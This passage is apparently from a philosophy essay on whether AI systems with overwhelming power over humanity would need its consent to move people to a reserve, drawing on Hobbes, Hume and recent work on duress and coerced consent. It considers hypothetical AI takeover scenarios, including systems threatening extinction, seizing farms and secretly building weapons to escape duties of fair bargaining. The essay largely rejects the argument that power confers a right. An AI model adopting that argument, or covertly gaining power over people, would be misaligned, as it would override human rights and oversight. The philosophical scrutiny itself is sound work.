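His objection works better against Hobbes's account of the people who are ruled. In chapter 15 of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that their obligation to obey God comes from their weakness, since they have made no covenant. The weaker party despairs of resisting and can't help giving way, which explains why people would obey but not why they should.

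Leibniz, in *Reflexions On Mr. Hobbes Work On 'freedom, Necessity And Chance'*, found something "strange and indefensible" in Hobbes's opinions, including the view that whatever God does is just because nobody above him can punish him. This is slightly unfair to chapter 31, which is about a right that God never had reason to give up. But Hobbes says that God rules because he is omnipotent, not gracious, so a cruel being with the same power would have the same right.

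### Does this apply to anyone but God?

Hobbes sometimes writes as if only God could have irresistible power. In *The Elements of Law*, which he circulated in 1640, he says that no man is strong enough to keep himself safe for long in a state of war. The chapter *Hobbes's Necessity, Theology and Natural Laws* describes a sovereign as only a person or group of people with a "modicum of physical power", which helps to explain why Hobbes tried so hard to secure the sovereign's position.

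The argument is general, though, and God is only one instance of it. Hobbes's test in *De Cive* is that all other people "with joyned forces" could not resist, which falls well short of omnipotence. Later in the same chapter he imagines a man whom no human power could resist and from whom his subjects could not hide their malice. Such a man wouldn't need to make anyone swear an oath, because he could punish every broken promise himself. He would be safe from plots and alliances, the two ways Hobbes's weakest man can kill the strongest. An AI system that could detect every conspiracy and defeat every army would be in the same position, even if it were nothing like a god.

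Hobbes also applies the principle to ordinary people. In *The Elements of Law*, he argues that someone who has defeated an enemy, or who has an infant or a weak person in his power, may secure his future rule over them, because it would be foolish to let them go and grow strong enough to attack him. He concludes that "irresistible might in the state of nature is right". A similar passage in *De Cive* adds the example of a healthy person's power over a sick one.

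This is hard to reconcile with chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, where a victor has no right to rule the defeated until they promise to obey. One possible explanation is that the two cases differ in how long the advantage lasts. A human victor needs the promise because he has to sleep, and his captives may escape or find allies. A power with a permanent advantage wouldn't need it. Several AI systems that could each resist the others would need agreements among themselves about who got what, but by Hobbes's reasoning they still wouldn't need one with humans.

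But irresistible power also weakens Hobbes's case for the original right. In *The Elements of Law* he says that our right to protect ourselves as we see fit comes from danger, and that the danger comes from equality. A being that nobody can threaten doesn't face that danger. In a note to *De Cive*, Hobbes adds that a man who claims to need something for his preservation without believing it can violate the law of nature. AI systems that could spare the Earth by giving up less than a billionth of their resources could hardly believe they needed it to survive. They might honestly fear that humans would one day build a rival to them, but then their power wouldn't yet be irresistible. Hobbes can't derive God's right from self-preservation either, since he says God has no ends. The right needs another source, which chapter 31 doesn't provide.

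### Hume's weak creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion about consent without assuming that anyone has a natural right to everything. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice, by which he mostly means the rules about property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He tests this by imagining situations in which those rules would be useless. If nature gave everyone all they could want, nobody would divide things up, just as nobody now divides up the air. If people cared about their neighbours as much as themselves, nobody would ask for a promise. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them without asking who owns it. Philosophers call the ordinary conditions between these extremes, with some scarcity and limited generosity, the circumstances of justice.

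Hume then adds a condition about power. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. The laws of humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but justice wouldn't restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he writes. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls the passage controversial and connects it with the requirement of a rough equality of power.

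The passage describes a reserve in the silent-power case almost exactly. It applies to consent as well as property, because Hume explains both by their usefulness. In his account, people may transfer property by consent because this encourages commerce, and they should keep their promises because this secures trust. So where justice has no use, asking for consent has no use either.

Perfect kindness, like perfect power, would make promises unnecessary. Hume asks why he should bind someone with a promise when he knows that the person already wants to make him happy. If humans knew that AI systems cared about them this much, a treaty would be pointless for both sides. But this would be hard to know, and people who weren't sure would have good reason to want the promise.

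Hume's position is gentler than Hobbes's, because it implies that AI systems would do wrong if they starved or tormented the people on a reserve. But the wrong would be cruelty, not theft, so nobody would have grounds to complain if AI systems wanted the reserve for some trivial purpose and painlessly moved everyone to a smaller and equally pleasant one.

Hume applies the idea to three real cases. He says humans are plainly in this position towards animals. European superiority over "barbarous Indians", he continues, "tempted us to imagine" that we were in the same position towards them, and led Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also says that men in many nations reduce women to something like slavery and, acting together, are strong enough to keep them there. But he thinks women can usually charm men into sharing society's rights with them.

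### The argument and its first premise

Hobbes and Hume give different reasons, but the shared argument against needing consent goes roughly like this:

1. The rules of justice, including the rule against taking what people have without their consent, bind a party only if it gains from keeping those rules with them.
2. A party that nobody can resist gains nothing by keeping such rules with people who can't harm it and have nothing that it couldn't simply take.
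3. Under an overwhelming power asymmetry, AI systems are in that position towards humanity.
4. So AI systems don't need humanity's consent, though for Hume they should still be kind.

The third premise is true more or less by definition. The second could fail if AI systems wanted something they couldn't take by force, such as freely given friendship, but it seems risky to rely on that. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first premise. The political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), called this general approach "justice as mutual advantage" and contrasted it with justice as impartiality, which asks what people could accept if bargaining strength didn't count. He found elements of both in Hume.

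Hume's passage on the weak creatures shows the mixture. Elsewhere in the section he says that justice comes from its usefulness to the public. Secure property would be extremely useful to the creatures, who could stop worrying that we might take their food, so when Hume calls justice "totally useless" here, he can only mean useless to us. He leaves the creatures out of the public because he says society requires a degree of equality, which our dealings with them lack. But the dispute is about whether power should decide who counts, and Hume assumes that it does.

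### Conquest, weakness and retaliation

Critics can object that the argument would license every conquest. Hume's remark about the Indians suggests how he would answer. His words "tempted" and "imagine" imply that Europeans were wrong about the facts, and the peoples they attacked could fight back, make alliances and take revenge. Very few conquerors have been irresistible in Hobbes's sense, so the argument would license very few conquests.

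This answer makes the injustice of conquest depend on the victims' ability to fight. If European weapons had been a thousand times better, Hume would have had to say that taking the land did the inhabitants no injustice, provided that the Europeans treated them gently. It also rewards becoming more dangerous to the people whom the duty of justice is meant to protect. A conqueror who has nearly won still owes his enemies justice, but he can escape that duty by crushing them completely. An AI system with a 20% chance of taking over would have to bargain fairly with humans, but could free itself of the duty by secretly building more weapons.

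Another reply is that weakness strengthens claims of justice. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that social contract theories go wrong by imagining an agreement for mutual advantage between parties of roughly equal power and ability, and so have trouble explaining what justice requires for people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and other animals. She starts instead from the dignity of each being and what it needs to live well, so someone who needs more help may be entitled to more.

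A follower of Hume could say that the duty of humanity already covers these cases. But suppose a paralysed man and his nurse are the last two people on an island. She feeds him, keeps him comfortable and treats him gently, but one day she burns his diary because she feels like having a fire. He can't stop her or punish her, yet it still seems that she has wronged him and should have asked first.

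Weakness explains only part of this. A baby is weaker than the paralysed man, yet nobody asks a baby's permission. Vulnerability gives people a strong claim to protection, but they have a claim to be asked because they can understand and decide. Hume stipulates that his creatures are rational, so they have both claims. Most adult humans do too, and they would still have both if AI systems were far more intelligent.

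Barry objects to mutual advantage mainly because it offers nothing to those too weak to help or harm anyone, who need justice most. It also seems wrong for moral standing to depend on the power to retaliate. If humans, after centuries on a reserve, discovered a weapon that could seriously hurt the AI systems, the AI systems would suddenly have a good reason to negotiate. But it would be strange to say that taking people's homes had done them no injustice before the discovery.

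Defenders of mutual advantage can fairly ask what would move the strong to respect the weak if fear and profit don't. Perhaps nothing would, and Barry's and Nussbaum's arguments might not change how AI systems with no concern for fairness act. But this is a problem about stability. Someone who ignores a duty does wrong even if he has no selfish reason to perform it. The first premise fails as an account of whom powerful parties can wrong, but it is quite plausible as an account of when they are likely to keep their agreements, and people negotiating over a reserve should take it seriously.

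### What follows for humanity's consent

If Hobbes and Hume were right, humanity's consent would give the AI systems no permission they didn't already have in the threat case or the silent-power case. The systems might still ask for it out of politeness or to keep people calm. The only moral question left would be how well they treated people, and for Hobbes even that might not be a moral question.

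Hobbes and Hume differ about an agreement made while humans could still resist. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, the irresistible man keeps his right because he never had a reason to give it up. AI systems that made such an agreement would have given up part of their right, and nothing in the chapter suggests that they would get it back by growing stronger. Hume, however, says that the obligation of justice is suspended when justice becomes totally useless. On his view, the agreement would seem to lapse once the AI systems had nothing more to gain from keeping it, which is when humans would need it most.

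If the argument fails, as it seems to, AI systems need consent before they take what people already have a right to, such as their homes, their freedom of movement and probably the Earth. They need it even though nobody can make them ask. But people who know that the other side could take everything are badly placed to refuse, which makes it hard for them to consent freely. Perhaps nobody in that position can give valid consent. Even then, the AI systems wouldn't be entitled to go ahead without it, just as a neighbour isn't entitled to take a garden because its owner is too ill to agree to a sale.

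## What is it about a threat that undoes consent?

A woman with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because she will die without it. A man hands a robber his wallet because the robber will shoot him if he doesn't. Each has only one tolerable option, yet only the woman's consent is valid. So a lack of good options can't be what invalidates consent. If it were, nobody could validly consent to life-saving surgery, and humanity could never validly accept a reserve in an emergency, whoever caused it.

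Locke replied to Hobbes that an agreement extracted by wrongful force binds nobody. This seems right about the robber, but it leaves open which kinds of pressure are wrongful and why one person's wrong should cancel another person's agreement. Recent philosophers have tried to answer both questions.

To test their accounts, suppose the AI systems demand that humanity move to a reserve covering a tenth of the Earth and give up the rest, or be killed. They allow a year for the decision. Governments debate the terms, most people vote to accept, and their representatives sign. The example uses land on Earth, where humanity's claim is strongest.

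### The overborne will

Perhaps a threat overpowers the victim's will, so that the choice isn't really his own. White examines Harry Frankfurt's careful version of this idea in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*. For Frankfurt, a threat coerces someone if he can't resist the desire to avoid the penalty and would prefer not to act on that desire. Frankfurt includes the second condition because people may also find a very attractive offer irresistible, and he hesitates to call such an offer coercive.

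White doubts both conditions. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't finish his reports by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job and could more easily resist that threat. The morally worse threat puts less pressure on his will. The second condition doesn't fit ordinary robberies either. The man who gives up his wallet wants to live, and he wholeheartedly approves of that desire. He wishes he weren't being robbed, but that wish is about his situation, not his motive.

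Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, compares two cases that differ in only one respect. A man wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In the first case, he tells the owner he will stop coming if he isn't let in, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the second, he says he will spread false rumours if he isn't let in, which would cost the club the same amount. The owner lets him in both times, for the same financial reason and in the same state of mind, but the consent is valid only in the first case. The owner's state of mind therefore can't explain why the consent is invalid in the second.

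The idea that a threat undoes consent by overbearing the will has a strange result in the threat case. People who voted in terror would not have consented, but people who weighed the options calmly would have. The AI systems could then make the treaty more binding by giving everyone more time to calm down.

Ferzan (2018), in *Consent and Coercion*, thinks people argue past each other about coercion because they ask two questions at once. One is whether the person who consented had so little choice that she didn't exercise her power to waive a right. The other is whether the person who pressured her acted wrongfully. Ferzan argues that a wrongful coercer can't rely on the consent he gets even if the other person had enough choice to waive her right, much as the law doesn't let people profit from their own wrongs. On this view, even a calm and well-informed vote for the reserve wouldn't let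 the AI systems rely on humanity's consent, because their own wrongdoing disqualifies them.

### Baselines, threats and offers

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, which is what would happen without the proposal. A threat makes refusing worse than the baseline, while an offer only adds an option. The surgeon makes an offer, because a patient who refuses is no worse off than if the surgeon had never come, whereas the robber makes a threat, because refusing him leaves a man worse off than if they had never met.

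The hard part is choosing the baseline. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner shouldn't be beating anyone. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so by this test the proposal is a threat.

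Alan Wertheimer built the moral baseline into his account more directly. According to Dougherty, Wertheimer held that a person's consent to a proposal fails when the proposal would leave her worse off than she has a right to be if she refuses, and when it is reasonable for her to give in. The nightclub owner has a right not to be lied about, but no right to a particular customer.

Humanity's agreement in the threat case is invalid by this test, since people have a right not to be killed and it is reasonable to prefer a tenth of the Earth to death. The verdict is less clear if the AI systems threaten only to dispossess people, because it depends on what they propose to take. Seizing people's homes would violate their rights. But if the AI systems said they would settle the distant galaxies with or without an agreement, and humanity had no title to those galaxies, refusal would leave nobody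 worse off than they had a right to be. Promising a few extra star systems in return for a signature would then be an offer rather than a threat.

Wertheimer's test also seems too narrow. Dougherty describes a terrorist who will set off a bomb in a city centre unless a distant farmer lets the terrorist pinch him. The explosion wouldn't violate any of the farmer's rights, but his consent to the pinch is surely invalid. Similarly, AI systems might threaten to torment a population of digital minds unless humanity accepted the reserve. People who gave in out of pity would have given something up under duress, even though nobody had threatened to harm them.

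A threat can be wrong even when the threatened act would violate no one's rights. White imagines someone who threatens to burn the only copy of his own book manuscript unless an acquaintance goes out with him. He may burn the manuscript, but he may not make its survival depend on whether she goes out with him. Blackmail raises the same problem, since a man might be free to tell a woman's husband about her affair and still wrong her by asking for money to keep quiet.

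On Japa Pallikkathayil's account, a threat undoes consent by removing an option the victim is entitled to. A robber's victim is entitled to keep both his money and his life. Because the robber has removed that option, handing over the money can't count as a real exercise of the victim's authority over it. White objects that people often give valid consent even when they have lost an option they were entitled to. If a property appraiser cancels a promised visit and offers to come a day earlier instead, you have lost an appointment you had a right to, but you can still validly agree to let her in on the earlier day.

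### Making the victim responsible

White thinks that a threat wrongly shifts responsibility. Adults are responsible for making sure that their own conduct is permissible. A mugger who says "your money or your life" announces that she won't do this, and that she will murder her victim unless he hands over his wallet. She wrongs him by making him responsible for preventing her crime, even if she never carries out the threat.

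This account explains why it usually matters whether the threatened act is itself wrong. The supervisor who threatens to damage her employee's tyres is asking him to keep her from doing wrong. The one who threatens dismissal isn't, because she is allowed to dismiss him. The account also covers the man with the manuscript, who makes someone else responsible for stopping him from ruining his career. It also distinguishes threats from friendly warnings. If you tell me that Ralph punches anyone who mentions his nose, I have to be careful around Ralph, but you haven't refused any responsibility of your own.

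In the threat case, the AI systems would make humanity responsible for preventing a massacre that the AI systems are obliged not to commit. White adds that the victim's responsibility is real, and that others might fairly criticise someone who refused a mugger's demand with callous disregard for a bystander's life. People who wanted to reject the reserve would face that criticism from everyone who wanted to live. All the danger would come from the AI systems, but humans would be arguing bitterly with each other about who was risking whose children.

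White mostly explains why threats are wrong, and suggests only in a footnote that coercion tends to invalidate consent because it is an impermissible way of getting people to agree. That can't be the full explanation, because consent is sometimes valid even when someone acted wrongly in getting it.

### Complaints and authorisations

Dougherty tries to say which wrongs matter. In the final version of the Complaint Principle, consent is invalid, with one exception, when three conditions hold:

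1. The person consents only because someone is attaching a penalty to her refusal.
2. She has a legitimate complaint against someone making the penalty depend on her refusal.
3. Her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives to refuse.

The third condition excludes irrelevant wrongs. Suppose the nightclub owner's wife humiliates him by saying in front of their friends that she will stop coming unless he lets her into the VIP area. She has wronged him, but his consent to letting her in is still valid, because the humiliation has nothing to do with why refusing would be bad for him.

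All three conditions hold in the threat case. People agree to move only because the AI systems will kill them otherwise, they can complain about that threat, and their complaint is about what it does to their choice. Dougherty doesn't require the penalty to be so terrible that nobody could reasonably resist it. The consent would still be invalid if the AI systems had threatened only to burn down one empty museum and that threat had decided the vote.

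The principle also covers cases in which nobody intends to pressure anyone. Dougherty imagines a man who knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who kindly warns her. Her consent is still invalid. AI systems might offer a reserve with a similarly well-meant warning. They could explain that their factories will eventually heat the planet until nobody can live outside the reserve, that they bear humanity no ill will, and that they thought people would want to know. If they could build fewer factories, this would still be duress, however sincere their concern.

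*Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty 2020) considers people who don't know what will happen if they refuse. On its account, consent is invalid if someone gives it because she believes, or thinks there is some chance, that refusing would bring an illegitimate penalty. Someone can be forced to dance at gunpoint even if the gun isn't loaded. So humanity's consent would be no more valid if the AI systems were bluffing and would never have killed anyone. Dougherty admits that this can be hard on recipients of consent who act in good faith and don't know that anyone is afraid of them, but AI systems that had just threatened extinction couldn't claim such ignorance.

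*Consent under Duress* (Dougherty 2024) extends the account to minor pressure, and also asks about duress from social norms, from nature, and from dangers the victim only imagines. According to the paper, more kinds of pressure damage consent than people usually suppose, though to different degrees. Acting on consent given under slight pressure may wrong someone only slightly. This answers the worry that the museum example sets the bar too low. The agreement would be defective, but much less so than one obtained by threatening to kill everyone.

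Dougherty calls the exception to the Complaint Principle the Authorization Principle. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. Neither of them can stop the bully, and the woman, who prefers the vase, asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Her consent is valid because she sincerely wants him to do it under the circumstances. He is acting for her, almost as if she had smashed it herself.

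The exception doesn't apply to whoever is making the threat. If humanity could decide what the AI systems did next, it would have them withdraw the threat and let everyone stay home. Even a written request to be moved to a reserve wouldn't express what humanity wants from them.

### Gilbert on coerced agreements

In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), Margaret Gilbert argues that coerced agreements oblige the people who make them. She treats an agreement as a joint decision that commits the parties together and that neither can cancel alone. Each owes it to the other to do what they decided. Whatever someone's reasons for entering the agreement, including fear, it is still a joint decision. But Gilbert doesn't claim that the obligation is an ordinary moral requirement, or that the victim must keep the agreement all things considered.

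Unlike the other accounts, Gilbert's view explains why a man who promises to pay a kidnapper next week, and then doesn't, may feel that he needs to justify himself. He has broken an agreement, and if there had been no agreement, he would have nothing to justify. On Gilbert's view, the agreement would also bind the AI systems to leave the reserve alone, just as it would bind humans to stay inside, whereas Locke holds only the stronger side to its word.

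But the AI systems need a right to nine-tenths of the Earth, and perhaps a right to push back anyone who returns, not just an obligation of this kind. If some people went home after ten years, the AI systems could truthfully say that humanity had agreed not to, but they couldn't infer from this that they owned the land or were entitled to use force. Gilbert's argument shows that a coerced agreement is still an agreement, but leaves open whether it changes anyone's moral rights over land.

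### A threat from somebody else

Humanity might also accept a reserve to escape a danger that the AI systems running the reserve didn't create. Imagine two groups of AI systems, each far stronger than humanity but unable to defeat the other. One is hostile and threatens to kill everyone who hasn't moved to a reserve by spring. The other can't prevent this, but it can shelter people on land it controls, and humanity asks it to.

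Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that serious and illegitimate threats make consent invalid even when they come from a third party. In Millum's main example, a man threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo from a particular parlour. The tattooist can't protect her, and she asks him to go ahead. Millum thinks her consent is invalid, but that the tattooist may still go ahead if this is a reasonable joint decision.

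Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, agrees that the tattooist may go ahead but thinks her consent must then be valid. The tattooist has respected her choice as far as he could, so she can't reasonably resent him and he has nothing to apologise for. If he doesn't wrong her by putting a needle in her arm, it must be because she has permitted it. Kiener argues that a reasonable joint decision has all the essential features of valid consent, so there is little reason to call it something else.

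Kiener therefore distinguishes consent that the recipient obtains by coercion from consent that coercion merely motivates. The recipient can obtain consent by coercion in three ways. He may make the threat or help to make it. He may exploit someone else's threat, for instance by charging five times the usual price for the tattoo. Or he may help the threat succeed by refusing to remove it when he easily could, for instance if the attacker admires the tattooist so much that he would back down after one phone call from him. If the tattooist does none of these things, the woman's consent is valid, even though she would never have gone to the parlour without the threat.

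Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, asks a similar question about a bodyguard whom someone hires because of another person's threat. The bodyguard is entitled to his fee, like the guard in the earlier example of the frightened shopkeeper, but the person making the threat is entitled to nothing. Enoch argues that people always consent to one thing rather than another, and that which alternative matters depends on what each party was entitled to beforehand. The client agrees to pay the bodyguard rather than go without a guard, and she had no prior right to his services. If she pays the person threatening her, she does so to avoid a beating, which she already had a right not to suffer.

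Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, think that Kiener's kind of answer overstates how valid the consent is. In their view, severe coercion by a third party leaves consent at most partly valid. Such consent weakens the recipient's duty not to act but doesn't remove it, so he also needs a strong independent reason to act, such as saving the victim's life. Even when he is right to go ahead, he still wrongs her to some extent and ought to regret it.

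Their account distinguishes two demands the hostile group might make. It might demand that people actually move into the reserve, in which case the second group can save them only by taking them in. Or it might demand only that humanity sign a treaty giving its land to the second group. Signing alone would then end the danger, and the second group would have no good reason to take the land. Bajaj and Tomlin would say that the partly valid consent isn't enough to permit taking it. Dougherty reaches the same result for a different reason, that people who sign only to satisfy the hostile group don't sincerely want anyone to act on the treaty.

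I find partial validity hard to accept for the tattooist, who seems to have nothing to regret except the situation. It is more persuasive for a reserve, because a reserve can outlast the emergency that justified it. If the hostile group were destroyed after fifty years, the second group would no longer be saving anyone by keeping people in the reserve. On the partial-validity account, it would lose its permission to keep them there, because nothing would outweigh its weakened duty not to. A defender of full validity would have to find that limit in what people originally agreed to.

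### Changing who made the danger

Suppose next that a natural plague will kill everyone within a year. The AI systems have a cure that works only in controlled surroundings, so people have to move to the reserve to receive it. In return, the AI systems ask for the rest of the Earth.

People could validly consent to the treatment and the move, just as the woman with appendicitis consents to surgery. A disease doesn't wrong anyone, and nobody is threatening them with it if they refuse. Dougherty treats natural hardship as part of the background to people's decisions, and Kiener's account seems to support the same conclusion, provided that the AI systems don't exploit the danger and couldn't easily remove it.

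Whether the payment is valid is a separate question. Kiener quotes Wertheimer's example of a driver who agrees to pay an extortionate $200 to have her car towed when it would otherwise be stuck for hours. Wertheimer thinks she may well have validly permitted the tow without owing the full amount. Similarly, humanity might validly accept the cure and the temporary move without validly transferring nine-tenths of the Earth, which isn't needed to treat the disease in the other tenth.

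Now suppose that the AI systems released the plague and can no longer call it back. A surgeon who had poisoned his patient, and was the only person who could save her, would be in a similar position. If she asked him to operate, he could surely do so, whether or not her consent was valid, but he couldn't charge her for it. The AI systems could likewise treat anyone who asked, but they would gain no right to the land, because people would be paying them to repair a harm they had caused. If the AI systems could still stop the plague and chose not to, this would be the same as the original threat case, except that the weapon would act more slowly.

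### Whether they may withhold help

Even if the plague is natural, a lot depends on whether the AI systems have the right to refuse to help. White compares a private investigator with a police detective. Each says he won't look into the theft of your jewels unless you pay him $1,000. The investigator is making a fair business proposal. The detective is threatening you, because investigating thefts is already his duty.

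AI systems in the detective's position would have no right to sell the cure. They might be in that position because they had taken over the world's hospitals and promised to run them, or because almost anyone who can save a life with little sacrifice ought to do it. How much a rescuer has to sacrifice is controversial, and Kiener deliberately leaves the question open. But overwhelming power makes it harder to object that helping demands too much. An AI system that could house all of humanity with a tiny fraction of its resources could hardly make that objection to handing out a medicine.

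Nozick's and Wertheimer's moral baselines can give different answers when there is a duty to rescue. Under Nozick's test, we ask what would happen if the AI systems behaved as they should, so withholding the cure is a threat whenever they have a duty to provide it. Under Wertheimer's test, it is a threat only if people have a right to the cure. Some philosophers think a rescuer can have a duty to save people who have no right to be saved. Under Wertheimer's test, they would have to say that selling the cure to such people was wrong but the sale was valid. White's account requires only the duty, because a seller who will do his duty only if the buyer pays has shifted responsibility whether or not the buyer has a right to the cure.

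If the AI systems owed nobody any help, most of these accounts would allow them to sell it, at least for a reasonable price. Dougherty leaves more room for doubt, because the Complaint Principle is about penalties. For offers, Dougherty suggests asking whether the person has a complaint against receiving one, but doesn't try to settle the question further. The blackmail cases show that someone can be free to do something without being free to use it as leverage. Perhaps AI systems could likewise be entitled to stay out of human affairs altogether, but not to make their help conditional on humanity giving up its home.

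### Whether they took the resources first

In the last variation, the AI systems quietly take over the farms, mines and power stations without threatening to kill anyone, and people begin to go hungry. The AI systems then offer a well-supplied reserve to anyone who will give up all further claims. Refusing leaves people as hungry as they already were, so compared with their present situation, this is a generous offer rather than a threat.

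The offer stops looking generous once we ask whose farms they were. If someone steals your coat in winter and later offers it back in exchange for your watch, his offer improves your options, but you don't owe him the watch. In Enoch's terms, the effect of humanity's consent depends on who was entitled to what before the exchange, and humanity was entitled to the farms. The starting point is still unfair if the AI systems wait a few months after taking the farms before they negotiate.

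If the AI systems had instead taken only asteroids that nobody owned or used, and then proposed to give humanity some of them in return for a promise not to interfere with the rest, that would be an ordinary offer. The same treaty might cover both the farms and the asteroids, and humanity's consent could be valid only for the asteroids.

The table compares five of these cases. With a factual baseline, the only question is whether refusing would leave people worse off than if the proposal had never been made. The column for White is based on the assumption that consent fails when the AI systems get it by shifting responsibility, which White only suggests. The column for Kiener extends Kiener's account to natural dangers. In the two plague cases, the verdicts are about giving up the land in exchange for the cure.

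| Case | Factual baseline | Rights baseline | White | Dougherty | Kiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems threaten to kill everyone | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| A hostile group makes the threat, and the AI systems can only offer shelter | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid if people sincerely ask | Valid |
| Natural plague, no duty to provide the cure | Valid | Valid | Valid | Open | Valid at a fair price |
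| Natural plague, duty to provide the cure | Valid | Invalid if people have a right to it | Invalid | Probably invalid | Invalid |
| AI systems seize the farms, then offer a reserve | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The table has no column for the overborne will because the result would depend on how frightened people were, and they might be equally frightened in every row. Bajaj and Tomlin would change the second row to "partly valid".

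The factual baseline gives the wrong answer in the last row, and probably in the one above it, because it lets the AI systems benefit from having already failed to do what they owed. The other accounts avoid this by assuming some view of what the parties owe each other. AI systems that sincerely believed they owed humanity nothing could therefore accept any of these accounts and still think the treaty valid. They would be mistaken about the farms, but showing this would require a theory of property as well as a theory of consent.

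## Is inequality of power enough to undo consent when nobody threatens?

Suppose people have gradually and lawfully handed over their factories, power stations and armies to AI systems, but still live where they always have. The AI systems propose that humanity give up nine-tenths of the Earth and move to the remaining tenth, which the systems will keep supplied with food and medicine. They say nothing about what they will do if people refuse, and everyone knows the systems could take the whole planet anyway. After a year of debate, two-thirds of voters say yes.

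In this version of the silent-power case, nobody has made a threat, so nothing is wrong with the vote if only wrongful threats count against it. But it seems odd to say that the AI systems now hold nine-tenths of the Earth as rightfully as somebody holds a house they have bought. One explanation is that the voters' consent was invalid. Another is that it was valid but the terms were unfair, so the AI systems may use the land but owe people more for it. A third is that the consent was valid and the terms were fair, and the problem is the unchecked power under which people on the reserve will live.

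### Agreements between unequals

Unequal parties make valid agreements every day. A shop assistant signs a contract with a supermarket chain, and a family takes out a mortgage with a bank that barely needs their business. If inequality alone made consent invalid, the assistant couldn't sell her work and the family couldn't buy a home. Alan Wertheimer's view avoids this result because it treats consent as valid unless the stronger party makes a wrongful proposal.

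In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier describes two defences of this permissive view before criticising it. The first appeals to respect for people's choices, since someone who stops a poor woman from making a bad bargain is deciding for her what is good for her. The second, more powerful defence is about consequences. A bank has no reason to lend to a poor farmer if his poverty makes his promise to repay void, so a rule meant to protect him would stop him from getting the loan. Michael Trebilcock adds that people who already had everything they needed would have no reason to make contracts.

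Wertheimer applied this even to very ugly bargains. In his example, a child will die without surgery that neither her mother nor the state can or will pay for. A millionaire offers to pay if the mother becomes his mistress. Wertheimer thinks the offer is probably immoral but the mother's consent is valid. The millionaire doesn't owe her the money, the offer leaves her no worse off, and a ban would only remove a way of saving the child.

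Gauthier replies that we should also look at the option that is missing. No surgeon can save both the leg and the life of a patient with gangrene, but a different health system would provide the surgery without the mother having to accept the millionaire's offer. Gauthier also draws on Wertheimer's concession that employers may not offer jobs in return for sex, because they need workers and would offer the same jobs on decent terms if the law forbade the indecent ones. Gauthier thinks that bans could help poor people more widely, because legal markets in desperate bargains can deepen the poverty that makes people accept them. This is plausible, but it depends on how each market works, and Gauthier offers arguments rather than data.

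The argument from consequences is much weaker for a reserve. The farmer loses his loan because the bank needs a promise that binds him. AI systems with overwhelming power don't need humanity's promise, so they could hand over the reserve, the food and the medicine without one. If they do want valid consent, they are like the employer who still needs workers, and a strict standard gives them a reason to improve their terms. A strict standard would hurt people only if the AI systems cared enough about consent to drop the plan without it, but not enough to make a better offer.

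The argument from respect is harder to dismiss. If weakness always made humanity's consent invalid, billions of competent adults would have no more say over their future than small children do.

### What people expected if they refused

People can be under duress even when nobody states a threat. If they voted yes because they feared the AI systems would otherwise drive them out with nothing, their consent is invalid on Dougherty's account.

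Power doesn't always undo consent, though. Suppose a woman sees a shivering stranger on an empty street and gives him her spare coat out of pity. He is much stronger than she is and would have grabbed it if she had walked past, but she doesn't know this. Her gift is still valid, and the coat is his. If she had noticed his fists and handed over the coat to avoid a beating, he would have no right to it, even if he had said nothing. He could have taken the coat in both cases, but only in the second does his power explain why she gave it to him.

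When one side holds overwhelming power, both sides know it, so every voter will have that power in mind, but it won't necessarily decide every vote. Some people might want the medicine so badly that they would accept the reserve even if the other side were no stronger than they are. Others might think that leaving most of the planet alone would be good for it. Their consent could be valid even if the consent of people who voted the same way out of fear was not.

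### Exploitation and unconscionable contracts

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of him, and this can happen through a deal that he enters willingly and that makes him better off. A captain whose ship is sinking may agree to pay a fortune for a rescue that takes the rescuers an hour. He gains from the deal because he would rather pay than drown, but he can still complain about the price. Similarly, the AI systems could exploit people on the reserve even if those people were healthier and better fed than before.

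Contract law has dealt with bargains between unequal parties for centuries. Dajani (2012), in *Contractualism in the Law of Treaties*, lists differences in power among the standard reasons for limiting freedom of contract, but notes that rules protecting people from their own bargains are more controversial than rules protecting outsiders. Apart from duress, English and Canadian courts have two main doctrines for such bargains.

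Undue influence concerns people who rely so heavily on someone's guidance that they may not be using their own judgement. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), an elderly farmer had given his bank a charge on his farmhouse to secure his son's business debts. The English Court of Appeal set the charge aside because he trusted the bank to advise him, and the bank, which stood to gain, hadn't told him to get advice elsewhere. People would be in a similar position if they had relied on AI systems for years as doctors, lawyers and political advisers, and then asked the same systems whether to accept the reserve.

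Unconscionability is broader. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's apps. To get the work, he had to accept a standard contract that sent all disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process would have cost him US$14,500, close to his annual income, and the contract didn't mention the fees. In 2017 he sued Uber in Ontario over employment standards, and Uber asked the court to halt the case because of the arbitration clause. In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges found the clause unconscionable and therefore invalid.

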